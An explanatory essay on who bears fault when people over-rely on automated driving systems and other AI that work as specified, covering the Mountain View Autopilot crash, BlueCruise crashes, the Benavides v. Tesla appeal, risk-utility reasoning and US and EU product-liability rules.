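# Who is at fault when people over-rely on an AI system that works as specified

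## What it means to misuse a system that works as specified

Overreliance on an AI system means accepting its output when that output is wrong, or giving it a task it is unfit to do. People over-rely on driving automation, diagnostic software and chatbots. Sometimes harm follows even though the system works as designed, because users trust it beyond the limits its maker has told them about. People who study such cases disagree about who is to blame and whether to call the system misaligned. AI safety researchers use that word for a system whose behavior or aims differ from what people want from it.

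A 2018 crash in California shows the pattern. On March 23, a man was commuting through Mountain View with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance suite, steering his car and controlling its speed. To use the steering function, a driver first had to accept an on-screen notice with instructions to keep his hands on the wheel, be ready to take over at any time, and not use the function where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". The owner's manual had more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations. About six seconds before impact, the car steered left out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp. The driver neither braked nor steered, most likely because of a game on his phone, and died after the car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. A drive-through after the crash showed a faded lane marking at the site, according to the US National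 Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

A system works as specified when it does what its maker designed it to do, but the design can leave out much that a driver would want. Tesla had not designed the car's collision warning or automatic braking to recognise the metal cushion in front of the barrier, so neither malfunctioned when the car gave no alert and did not brake. Whether the swerve was a malfunction is more arguable. The NTSB attributed it to the vision software's limited ability to keep the car in the correct lane, which is roughly the kind of failure the notice covered.

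A specification also differs from the *stated limits*, the conditions of use and user duties that a maker sets out in manuals, alerts, disclaimers or terms of use. For example, Ford designed the adaptive cruise control in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow, above 65 mph, for a vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that the owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times but did not specifically tell them about this limit. A driver who expected the car to brake for a stopped vehicle would have misjudged a system that worked as designed, without having been told the specific fact he needed.

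### The driver's half of the job

SAE International, a standards body, sorts driving automation into levels, starting at Level 0, which means no automation. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system, also called *partial driving automation*, does both at once. Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems.

The human does the rest of the driving. At Level 2 the driver must monitor the automation, stay aware of the traffic, understand the system's limitations and be available to take full control at any moment. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (Perez, Terranova and colleagues, 2024) says this may happen "with little or no warning". Because understanding the limitations is one of the driver's duties, a driver who never learned them has, on paper, already failed at part of the job.

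A driver who takes his hands off the wheel has the same duty to supervise, because the system's level of automation has not changed. BlueCruise, for example, has a hands-free mode that works only on certain mapped highways. The mode relies on a *driver monitoring system*, a camera and software that check whether the driver is attentive and alert him when he looks away for too long.

So nobody can judge how safe a Level 2 system is from the machine alone. In comments on federal rules for automated vehicles, the NTSB called driver attention "an integral component" of such a system. Engineers sometimes assess the safety of the machine and its user together, which they call the *joint system*. A lane-keeping function that rarely fails may be quite safe with an alert driver but lethal with a distracted one.

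### Three things people call misuse

The word "misuse" covers at least three different ways of going wrong with a system like this.

A driver can misuse a driving system by using it in the wrong place. Every driving system has an *operational design domain*, the road, speed, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. Tesla designed Autopilot's steering function for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. At the time of the Mountain View crash, however, drivers could switch Autopilot on wherever it could detect lane markings, so they could use it outside its design domain.

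A driver can also misuse a system by using it in the right place but not supervising it. In San Antonio in 2024, a driver was using BlueCruise hands-free on an interstate where Ford permitted it. He kept looking at the navigation screen for directions to a charging station and hit a car that had stopped in his lane.

The remaining kind of misuse is using a system for a purpose its terms forbid. Suppose a swindler uses a chatbot to write convincing fraudulent letters, which its terms prohibit. Hardly anyone would dispute that the fraud is his fault. Such cases raise questions about security, but they are not cases of overreliance, because the swindler has not trusted the system too far and may have judged its abilities perfectly. The puzzle about blame arises mostly when people use a system in the wrong place or without the supervision it needs.

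Real cases do not always fit a single kind of misuse. The Mountain View driver was on a divided highway, as Tesla intended, but may have been outside the design domain for the few seconds when the lane marking was faded. A drunk driver who switches on a Level 2 system to get himself home is using it for a purpose it does not have, and is also in no state to supervise it. The distinction still matters because different kinds of misuse have different remedies. A map and a location lock can keep people from using a system on roads it wasn't designed for, but they can't stop a driver from reading his phone on a road where the system is meant to be used.

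Perez and colleagues looked at when drivers used the Level 2 features in 47 non-luxury cars from a larger study of everyday driving. Most use was on motorways, as the designers expected. This is mildly reassuring, though road type is only one part of a design domain. On trips where drivers switched the features on, the features were active for about 32 percent of the time. The researchers also saw signs of potential misuse, but left a measurable definition of misuse to future work.

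### Misuse with and without intent

The research vocabulary goes back to a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley, who divided the ways people deal with automation into four categories. *Use* is voluntarily turning automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so even in the original scheme, a user's error may stem from a mistake by designers or managers.

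Disuse matters here because measures against misuse can cause it. People often stop using a system because of false alarms, which designers cause when they ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a hazard is present in one situation out of 1,000, and an alarm catches 99 percent of hazards but also sounds in 1 percent of harmless situations. Over 100,000 situations, it sounds for 99 of the 100 hazards and in 999 of the 99,900 harmless situations. The driver hears about ten false alarms for every true one and may well stop listening. Ford gave a similar reason for its choice about stationary vehicles. At high speed the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking for nothing endangers the surrounding traffic. That choice spares drivers false alarms, but it also means the system may not brake for a vehicle that really is stopped, and an inattentive driver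 can hit it.

Two narrower terms describe how overreliance happens. *Automation complacency* is poorer monitoring of an automated system, typically after it has worked reliably for some time. *Automation bias* is following a system's advice, or missing what it fails to flag, instead of weighing the other evidence available. Even specialists use "overreliance" and "misuse" loosely. In its 2026 report on BlueCruise, the NTSB defined overreliance as using automation without properly monitoring it, or in situations it is not designed for, and added that people sometimes call this misuse. Yet its probable cause for one of the crashes cited "overreliance on and misuse of" the system, as if these were two things.

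In everyday speech, misuse usually means something more culpable, where a person knows the limits and chooses to ignore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, seems to come closer to this sense in a description of its research on driver interfaces. It lists "mode confusion", in which a driver mistakes what the system is currently doing, separately from "function misuse/abuse". That fits the idea that an honest mistake is not misuse, although a list is not enough to establish a definition. NHTSA also treats abuse as a problem with drivers, whereas Parasuraman and Riley attributed it to designers and managers.

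Which sense of "misuse" is meant matters a great deal, because much overreliance is not deliberate. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See say misuse occurs when people "inadvertently violate critical assumptions" and rely on automation inappropriately. They attribute this to *overtrust*, trust that exceeds what the system can do. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, then ran aground. The crew had not chosen to ignore any instruction. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, which discusses chatbots and other language models, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) likewise describe overreliance as "typically unintentional". They mention lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations without knowing that a language model had made up the cases.

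The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, cites a study in which between 27 and 79 percent of consumers misunderstood the limits of various crash avoidance technologies in their own vehicles, though this figure is not specific to Level 2 systems. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) describes an experiment in which 96 people drove a car whose steering assistance could be set to be more or less capable. Some participants received training that matched the setting, and others received training that promised more or less than the car could do. On public roads, drivers who had been taught to expect more were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whatever the car's real ability. The training made no measurable difference to how quickly drivers responded to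 a staged emergency, so the experiment is stronger evidence that expectations affect behaviour at the wheel than that they affect crashes.

In CBS News' *Most semi-automated vehicle systems fall short on safety, new test finds*, David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, spoke of people who "either intentionally, or unintentionally" misuse partial automation. Misuse can also be partly intentional. The NTSB had evidence that the San Antonio driver understood what BlueCruise could and could not do, and he chose to look at the screen. But he probably did not choose to stop supervising, at least not explicitly. Each glance was a small decision, and together they amounted to neglect. He plainly misused the system by the broad definition, but it is hard to say whether he did by the narrow one.

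### Cause, fault, liability and the duty to prevent

Even when everyone agrees that a user over-relied on a system, several questions about responsibility remain, and each has to be answered separately.

A *cause* of a harm is something that helped produce it. Harms usually have many causes, some of which involve no wrongdoing towards the victim. The cushion in front of the Mountain View barrier was out of order because another vehicle had struck it 11 days earlier, and the NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it in time. The earlier crash therefore helps explain his death, but it would be odd to blame the earlier driver for his death.

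*Moral fault* means having acted wrongly, and it depends on what a person knew, what they could control and what one could fairly expect of them. Intent therefore matters, but a person can also be at fault for harm they did not intend. A driver who forgets to check the mirror, for example, may be at fault because they were responsible for taking care.

A party is *legally liable* when the law holds it responsible, usually by making it pay. A party can be liable without having done anything morally wrong, as when an employer must pay for an employee's careless driving on the job. Under *comparative fault*, a court divides responsibility among the parties by percentage, so a maker can still be liable when a driver is also at fault. Product law also recognises the *design defect*, a flaw in the design itself that is present even when the product is built and works exactly as planned. A maker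 who proves that a system worked as specified can therefore still face a claim that the specification was bad.

The *duty to prevent* is the duty to act so that the harm does not happen again, and it may fall on people who bear no fault for the last time. After Mountain View, one of the NTSB's new recommendations asked makers of portable devices, including Samsung and Sony, to build in a function that locks distracting features while a vehicle is moving, though most of them had no connection with the crash. For the maker of the automation itself, the argument usually concerns *foreseeable misuse*, meaning use that goes against the instructions in a way the maker could reasonably have predicted. If a maker can predict the misuse, is it enough to tell users the system's limits (*disclosure*), or must the maker build the system to enforce them?

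Keeping these questions apart matters especially when reading crash reports. The NTSB determines probable causes and recommends improvements. Under its own regulation, it does not assign fault or blame, or investigate to settle anyone's rights or liabilities. Federal law also keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages arising from the accident. Its reports can still sound like verdicts, since a probable cause may include a driver's "failure to respond" or a company's "inadequate" integration of its systems. These phrases name things that might have prevented the crash or made it less severe if they had been done differently. An argument about fault can start from them, but it also needs a premise about what the driver or the company owed to others.

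Some hold that a user who has been clearly told a system's limits and agreed to them is responsible for staying within them. Others reply that a maker who can foresee overreliance and reduce it at reasonable cost shares the fault or bears most of it. Whether the system is misaligned is a partly separate question, since one could blame the maker without calling the system misaligned. Autopilot's failure to brake for the barrier in Mountain View was not misalignment if the standard is the maker's specification. It is much less clear that a system can meet its specification and still count as aligned if the standard is what people want from a car that steers itself, including people who get bored and look at their phones.

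## The case that the informed user is at fault

The case for blaming the user starts from an ordinary thought. If someone tells you how to use a dangerous thing safely, and you agree and then do otherwise, the harm that follows is your fault. Spelled out, the argument has six steps:

1. The user knew what the system could not do and what he had to do himself.
2. He had control, because he could overrule the system or switch it off at any moment.
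3. He was able to do what the maker asked of him.
4. He chose not to.
5. Someone who knowingly and avoidably breaks the conditions for using a thing safely is at fault for the harm that results.
6. A maker that stated those conditions, and delivered what it promised, does not share the fault.

Few real crashes fit these steps as well as the one in Mountain View. The driver's wife remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel, and he watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time. He also knew about the danger at that spot. Four days before he died, he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The NTSB identified two earlier commutes on which the car had steered left, apparently near the same wedge of pavement. He had steered it back within two seconds, so he was able to correct the car there in time. The game open on his phone on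 the morning of the crash had also been open during his drive to work on each of the four days before.

He also seems to fit NHTSA's definition of misuse, which the NTSB report cites. A person misuses an automated system when he knows and understands its limits and instructions and deliberately acts against them. This can include a driver who knows he must supervise but does something else, but it would not include the crew of the *Royal Majesty*, who did not know that their navigation system had failed.

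### Knowing the limits and being able to comply

Researchers can test whether users know the limits and whether they are able to comply. Whether users have control is also partly a question of fact. A driver can always turn the wheel, but this helps only if he notices in time that he needs to.

A driver can know his duty, which is to watch the road and be ready to take over, without knowing the system's limits, such as which obstacles it doesn't brake for. Nearly every driver knows the duty, but the study that the Government Accountability Office cites suggests that many people misunderstand the limits. Someone who blames the user can reply that knowing the duty is enough, since a driver who is watching the road doesn't need to know which obstacles the system misses. I think this is a good reply, but it depends heavily on people being able to keep watching. The Mountain View driver's two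 corrections show that he could catch the error on a given morning, but not that he or anyone else could do so every morning for years.

The last two steps are moral claims, and no experiment will settle them. The best reply to the claim that breaking the conditions puts the user at fault is that the conditions have to be fair. If a ladder maker printed "never shift your weight" on every ladder, customers who fell would all have broken the rule, but we would hardly blame them. The reply to the claim that the maker doesn't share the fault is that more fault for one party need not mean less for another. Suppose a landlord warns his tenants about a loose stair but leaves it loose for years. A tenant who trips on it while reading her phone has been careless, but the landlord is still at fault for not fixing it.

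### What Tesla and Ford have said

Tesla told the NTSB that the limits of an operational design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It also said Autopilot was safe even on roads without a centre divider, if the driver stayed alert and ready to take over.

This seems to conflict with Tesla's own on-screen notice that the steering function was for highways with a centre divider. The two are consistent if the notice describes where the system performs well and the driver compensates for its weaknesses everywhere else. But then safety on other roads depends almost entirely on the driver's attention. Almost any driving aid is safe if the driver catches every mistake it makes, so Tesla's statement gives little reason to think that Autopilot is safe on undivided roads with the drivers it actually has. The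 NTSB responded that a system that depended on constant attention and good judgement from drivers was "designed to fail".

Ford made a narrower claim in 2026, after the NTSB presented its findings on the two fatal BlueCruise crashes. A spokesperson said that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores, in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. Ford also said it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations. It did not say that the drivers were to blame, though that is easy to infer, especially in the Philadelphia crash, where the driver was speeding, intoxicated and using a phone. But the absence of broken equipment shows only that the system worked as specified. The same investigation found a problem with the specification, which was that Ford's driver monitoring let glances away from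 the road go unnoticed.

### The appeal in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida held Tesla 33 percent responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside, calling the crash "entirely the doing of a driver who was reckless in the extreme". The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and was feeling around for a dropped phone when he ran a stop sign and hit a parked car. He admitted that controlling the car was his job even with Autopilot on, and that on earlier trips the car had stopped at that sign only because he braked.

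On Tesla's account, the crash hardly involved overreliance. The company rejected the plaintiffs' talk of "complacent drivers" and described an ordinary reckless driver who happened to be in a Tesla. The plaintiffs alleged that he was relying on Autopilot to slow or stop for obstacles (Fortune, 2025). If they were right, his trust in the car helps explain why he looked for the phone.

Tesla also argued both that its warnings were extensive and that no flaw in the manual could have caused the crash, because the driver never read it. These points may both be good in law, but they are in tension. A manual he never opened did not inform him, so the argument from informed choice has to rest on what he knew from elsewhere. Tesla pointed to the alerts in the car, including one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, though the visual ones could help only if he looked at them.

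Tesla appealed, and on July 9, 2026 several groups filed briefs on its side. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber, an insurers' association and two other business groups argue that a maker has no duty to add features that are not standard in its industry. Under Florida law, courts consider whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. They judge the design by the state of the art when the maker built the product. The plaintiffs said that the car should have had a driver-facing camera, automatic braking for objects outside the lane, and geofencing, which blocks a feature outside approved areas. According to Tesla, more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, but only the Cadillac CT6 used geofencing and only four had driver-facing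 cameras. Tesla added that the CT6 was a different kind of product because it allowed hands-free driving.

The coalition's best point is that the plaintiffs said this car needed these features because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. Tesla might therefore have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance, and the coalition calls this an "innovation tax". The worry is real, but it is normal for a new feature to create a need for new safeguards, just as a power saw needs a guard that a handsaw does not.

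The coalition also seems to understate the legal test. It quotes the consumer test in full, which covers a product used "as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable manner", but when it later sums up the maker's duty, it mentions only use "as intended". That leaves out reasonably foreseeable use, which much of the dispute is about.

The coalition says that Tesla had no duty to warn drivers that speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone is dangerous, because everyone knows it. This seems right for an ordinary car. It is less clear for a car that usually steers and brakes for itself, because drivers can more easily underestimate the danger of looking away. The coalition adds that too many warnings about commonsense risks will lead people to ignore all warnings. That may well be true, but it seems to weaken the defence of Tesla, which relied on warnings.

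### Whether Tesla deserved punishment

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm that promotes free enterprise, addresses only the punitive damages. It points out that the plaintiffs tried the case under *strict liability*, which can make a maker pay for a defective product without proof that it was careless, but that punitive damages require conduct close to manslaughter. The foundation argues that a court should not award them if the maker followed industry standards, if it took steps to reduce the risk, or if someone else was mainly at fault, and that all three were true in Tesla's case. It relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused punitive damages in another Autopilot case because the technology was state of the art and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse.

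The Chamber's coalition likewise calls Tesla's conduct "not remotely reprehensible", saying that the company was trying to improve safety and deceived no one. But before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit, Fortune reported. Following industry practice is some evidence of care, but a whole industry can be slow to take precautions. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other makers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Even if the foundation is right about punishment, Tesla could still owe its share of the compensation, since a maker can be at fault without acting outrageously.

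The plaintiffs also claim that Autopilot induces reckless driving. The foundation answers that the same could be true of seatbelts and airbags, and that courts have refused to hold manufacturers liable for reckless drivers. In 2018, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Apple was liable for inducing a driver to text on an iPhone. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Autopilot, unlike a phone, is meant to do part of the driving.

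There is also a dispute over how to limit Tesla's punitive damages. Florida normally caps them at three times compensation, which could mean Tesla's share or the total. The jury set total compensation at about $129 million and Tesla's share at 33 percent, or $42.57 million. Three times that share is about $128 million, less than the $200 million award, while three times the total is about $387 million. The trial judge used the total. The coalition objects that under this method a company 1 percent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. This seems to me a strong objection to the size of the award, though it doesn't show that Tesla was blameless.

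Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also asked the court to apply the cap to Tesla's share if it upheld punitive damages, though they preferred that it rule for Tesla outright or order a new trial. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the states mainly argued that excessive punitive damages deter innovation that benefits society.

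### Choice, carelessness and careful drivers

Three further considerations support blaming the user, and people can find them persuasive even if they have no interest in protecting car companies.

One reason to blame the informed user is respect for adult choice. Tesla said that it designed Autopilot to let drivers "exercise ultimate control over their own car", and that geofencing would have undercut their autonomy. We let adults ride motorcycles and climb mountains, and it can be insulting to build every product on the assumption that its owner won't listen. But an adult can accept a risk only for himself. Benavides Leon, who had got out of a parked car to look at the stars, had not agreed to anyone's terms. Her family could fairly blame the driver, but his consent does not answer any complaint they have against Tesla. Choice also depends on what people have been led to believe. Marquette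 University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* suggests that juries may be more willing to blame designers when companies market their systems as the start of an "autonomous" future. Tesla said that this driver had neither heard nor read Elon Musk's statements about its cars.

Shifting blame to makers could also make users careless. A driver who expects the manufacturer to pay has a little less reason to keep his eyes on the road. I'd guess any effect is small where drivers are risking their own lives. It may be larger when others bear the danger, as in the BlueCruise crashes, where the drivers had minor injuries and the people they hit died. But sharing fault need not excuse the driver, and the *Benavides* jury still assigned the driver in that case 67 percent of the fault. A maker that never pays for foreseeable misuse also has less reason to prevent it.

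The last argument is that safeguards can make a system less useful to careful users. Tesla argued that geofencing would have kept attentive drivers from using a helpful system on many roads, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars stop for dangers that weren't there. ICLE, a law and economics centre, argues more generally in a letter to the California Supreme Court about another driver-assistance case that trying to make a product perfectly safe often makes people less safe in other ways. How much careful drivers would lose depends on the safeguard. Geofencing takes the feature away from everyone on the excluded roads, whereas a camera that checks where the driver is looking should be only a small inconvenience to an attentive driver.

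This argument depends on the moral premise that careful people shouldn't have to put up with restrictions meant for careless ones. The premise has some force, but we don't usually treat it as decisive. Many people without children struggle with childproof medicine caps, and few of them would say the caps are unfair to them.

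## The case that designers answer for misuse they can foresee

Childproof caps also point towards a different view of fault. A parent who leaves pills within a toddler's reach has been careless. But a drug company can predict that some parents will do this, and a safer cap costs little, so most people expect the company to fit one. Applied to AI systems, the argument has five steps:

1. The designer can predict that some users will rely on the system beyond its stated limits.
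2. The designer can also predict that this will hurt people.
3. A change to the design would prevent much of the harm, at a reasonable cost in money and usefulness.
4. Someone who can foresee serious harm from what they sell, and can prevent it at reasonable cost, ought to prevent it.
5. A designer who leaves the pattern of misuse in place is therefore at fault for the resulting harm, even if each user is also at fault.

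The designer only has to predict that some users will stop paying attention, not which ones. Suppose inattention causes a fatal crash on one trip in ten million. Any one driver can go a lifetime without seeing the danger, but a company whose cars make a million trips a day can expect a fatal crash about every ten days.

Someone who blames only the user will probably object to the fourth step by saying that a designer may assume adults will do what they agreed to do. A driver with a green light may likewise assume that cross traffic will stop, but if he sees a lorry running the red light, he has to brake, even though he has the right of way. A designer whose records show drivers looking at their phones is in a similar position. The main difference is that braking takes almost no effort, while redesigning a car can cost a great deal, so the argument needs a limit on how much it requires designers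 to spend.

### Why blaming the user does not clear the designer

A user's carelessness does not reduce the designer's fault, although people often argue as if the two had to divide a fixed amount of fault between them. If a careless tenant falls on a loose stair, her carelessness does not change what her landlord knew about the stair or could have done about it. In the same way, a user's carelessness does not change what the designer knew about the risk of misuse or could have done to reduce it.

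Courts do assign percentages that add up to 100, as the *Benavides* jury did, but that is because they have a single sum of damages to divide. They could divide it differently without changing their view of what anyone did. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, a maker owes the victim no less when a third party also caused the harm, though it may owe less if the victim was at fault. If a court applying that rule had found the car in *Benavides* defective, Tesla could have owed the victims all of the roughly $129 million in compensation, rather than a third of it. It might then have recovered some of the money from the driver, whose conduct would have been just as reckless under that rule.

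None of this shows that the designer's fault is as great as the user's. A company that fails to prevent a rare misuse may have done much less wrong than a driver who speeds through a stop sign.

### Remove the hazard, guard against it, then warn

Safety engineers deal with hazards in a standard order. If they can, they remove the hazard by changing the design. If they can't, they put a guard between the hazard and the people it could hurt. They rely on warnings only for the danger that remains. If a car's cruise control does not brake for stopped vehicles at high speed, removing the hazard would mean making the car brake for them. A guard might be a driver monitoring system that slows the car if the driver ignores its alerts, and a warning might be a sentence in the manual.

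The main reason for this order is that a warning works only if the user reads it, remembers it and acts on it every time, while a design change doesn't depend on any of that. Some lapses are also involuntary. In an example by American legal scholars, a worker jumps onto the back step of a moving garbage truck, loses his balance and catches his foot in the compactor, next to a large red sign telling him to keep his feet away. He might have agreed with the sign and still slipped, and a driver whose mind wanders after an uneventful hour is in much the same position. Warnings also do nothing directly for bystanders, who have no chance to read them. Because a warning costs so little, a maker can almost always justify one more, which adds to the overload that Tesla's own supporters complain of and, as Open Casebook's *Products Liability* notes, can confuse users.

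The order of removing a hazard, then guarding against it, then warning about it is not absolute. Removing the hazard from a kitchen knife would leave a bad knife, and people may bypass a guard that annoys them. The hazard of an AI system is often that it is sometimes wrong, and designers cannot simply remove its errors. In practice, they then choose between guarding against the errors and warning people about them.

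### What American courts ask about a design

American product law once gave warnings more weight. Many courts follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under a comment in the 1965 edition, sellers could assume that users would read and heed a warning, and a product that was safe when used as the warning said was not defective. Courts around that time also tended to look at a product's intended use. A 1963 California decision covered products "unsafe for [their] intended use", according to In Compliance Magazine.

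The Restatement (Third) of Torts, from 1998, is stricter on makers. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product "not reasonably safe". In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* explains that the comments extend this to foreseeable misuse. The drafters also dropped the old rule on warnings. A maker should design out a risk if it reasonably can and a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. The drafters wrote that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". If no reasonable alternative exists, adequate warnings are normally enough.

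The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) shows how this works when a user ignores a very clear warning. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded. A label on the tyre warned users never to do this and showed an exploding tyre throwing a worker into the air. It also instructed them to use a mounting machine or other restraint and never to lean over the tyre while inflating it, but Martinez ignored all of these warnings. His lawyers argued that a stronger, more uniform steel wire in the edge of the tyre would have kept it from exploding, and did not criticise the label. Goodyear had been using such wire in some light truck tyres since 1977, and Goodrich adopted it in others in 1991, a year after making the tyre that injured Martinez.

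Goodrich argued that a tyre could not be defective if it carried a clear warning and was safe for anyone who followed it. The court disagreed and upheld the jury's verdict, which assigned Goodrich all of the responsibility. Martinez had mistakenly thought the rim was the right size because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off it, and his employer had not given him a working mounting machine. But the court did not rest its decision on these excuses. It reasoned that people often fail to follow basic warnings, so a warning should not automatically settle whether a product is defective.

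The dissenting judges thought that the label made the tyre reasonably safe, and pointed out that few accidents had been reported with tyres carrying it. Accident numbers matter because if a label prevents nearly every accident, a better design can prevent few more. The majority agreed that the numbers were relevant, but left the jury to weigh them.

*Martinez* also limits what a maker has to do by requiring the injured person to show that the safety benefits of the alternative design would foreseeably outweigh its disadvantages, including cost, loss of usefulness and new dangers. According to a note to a New Jersey Courts jury instruction, the maker's design is not automatically defective just because the proposed alternative is better on balance. The law varies by state, so a Texas ruling does not decide a case in Florida.

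### A worked example

A *risk-utility test* weighs a design's costs against its benefits. In an invented example, a carmaker sells a million cars with a Level 2 system. A camera that monitors the driver would cost $100 per car, or $100 million, and would prevent 20 deaths over the cars' lifetimes. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, the benefit is $260 million, so the carmaker should fit the camera.

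The $13 million is the sum of what many people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If each of a million people would pay $13 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. On these figures, the camera is worth $260 per car and breaks even if it prevents just under eight deaths.

The result can change with facts that have little to do with the price of a camera:

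| Invented case | Benefit | Cost | Is the camera worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $260 million | $100 million | Yes |
| A warning already prevents 14 of the 20 deaths | $78 million | $100 million | No |
| False alarms are as bad for each owner as losing $200 | $260 million | $300 million | No |
| The same false alarms, but the camera also prevents 100 serious injuries worth $1 million each | $360 million | $300 million | Yes |

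A cheaper safeguard can also change the answer. Suppose better software for the steering-wheel sensor would cost $20 per car and prevent 15 of the deaths. Using the camera instead would cost another $80 million and prevent five more deaths, a benefit valued at $65 million. The carmaker could reasonably choose the software over the camera, but it could not justify omitting both.

The test applies to the missing feature rather than to the car as a whole. The New Jersey instruction quotes the legal scholar David Owen, who asks whether the failure to adopt a particular feature was, on balance, right or wrong. So a carmaker can't win just by showing that its driver assistance saves lives overall, because the same system with a camera might save more.

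Adding everything up also hides who gains and who loses. The owner pays for the camera and puts up with the alarms, but some of the people it saves are in other cars or on foot. An owner's reluctance to pay $100 is a poor reason to leave a pedestrian at risk. The Restatement also lets a jury look beyond the arithmetic and consider what consumers expect, including expectations that come from marketing. A company that advertises its system as nearly self-driving may therefore find it harder to defend leaving the camera out.

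### NHTSA's 2016 guidance

Regulators can act on foreseeable misuse without waiting for a lawsuit. NHTSA can order a recall when a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. In a September enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) told carmakers that a design may pose such a risk if it doesn't guard against reasonably foreseeable distraction or error. One of its examples was a "semi-autonomous" system that lets the driver give up control but doesn't adequately allow for the driver being distracted when they have to take it back. The Mountain View crash, 18 months later, fits this description well, and the NTSB counted Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. A carmaker could reply that a Level 2 driver never gives up control, though this is true more by definition than in practice.

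NHTSA relied partly on a 1975 court decision about General Motors wheels. The court held that a vehicle or part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, including failures from foreseeable mistreatment by owners, which it called "ordinary abuse". It said the law protected "lackadaisical" owners as well as careful drivers who followed the manufacturer's instructions. Applying this to overreliance takes a further step, because a broken wheel has plainly failed, while a Level 2 system can work as specified even when its driver looks away.

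The bulletin is guidance without the force of law, and NHTSA acknowledged that it does not require vehicles that "never fail". The bulletin also doesn't always rank design above warnings. Another of its examples is an electronic gearshift that gives the driver no feel for which gear he has selected, so he may get out thinking the car is in park. A maker could deal with this by immobilising the car when the door opens, or by "providing an effective warning". A loud alarm as the driver opens the door might well count as effective, but a line in the manual probably would not.

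### The European rules

The EU's new liability directive covers products, including software, that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, come close to addressing overreliance. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, they state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. They also count some misuse as foreseeable use, such as misuse resulting from a machinery operator's "lack of concentration". Makers can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, so a driver who taps "accept" on a notice can still claim compensation, though a court may reduce it if he was at fault.

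Another recital may help carmakers avoid liability for some misuse. It says foreseeable use includes use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A carmaker could argue that it doesn't have to design for drivers who are drunk or holding a phone, because they are usually breaking the law, whereas a driver whose attention drifts may not be. That would be odd, since using a phone is one of the most predictable things drivers do. The directive is too new for any court to have settled the point.

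The EU's AI Act requires precautions before anyone is hurt. Providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk must assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must also address those risks in nearly the same order as engineers do. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, they should reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls where appropriate for risks they cannot eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. The duty covers only risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce.

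The European Commission's *Recital 65* page again explains foreseeable misuse in terms of "readily predictable human behaviour", but without the word "lawful". But it indicates that providers need not give the AI system extra training to address such misuse, although the Act encourages them to consider it. This could leave out an important remedy for language models, which might learn in training to express doubt or decline a task.

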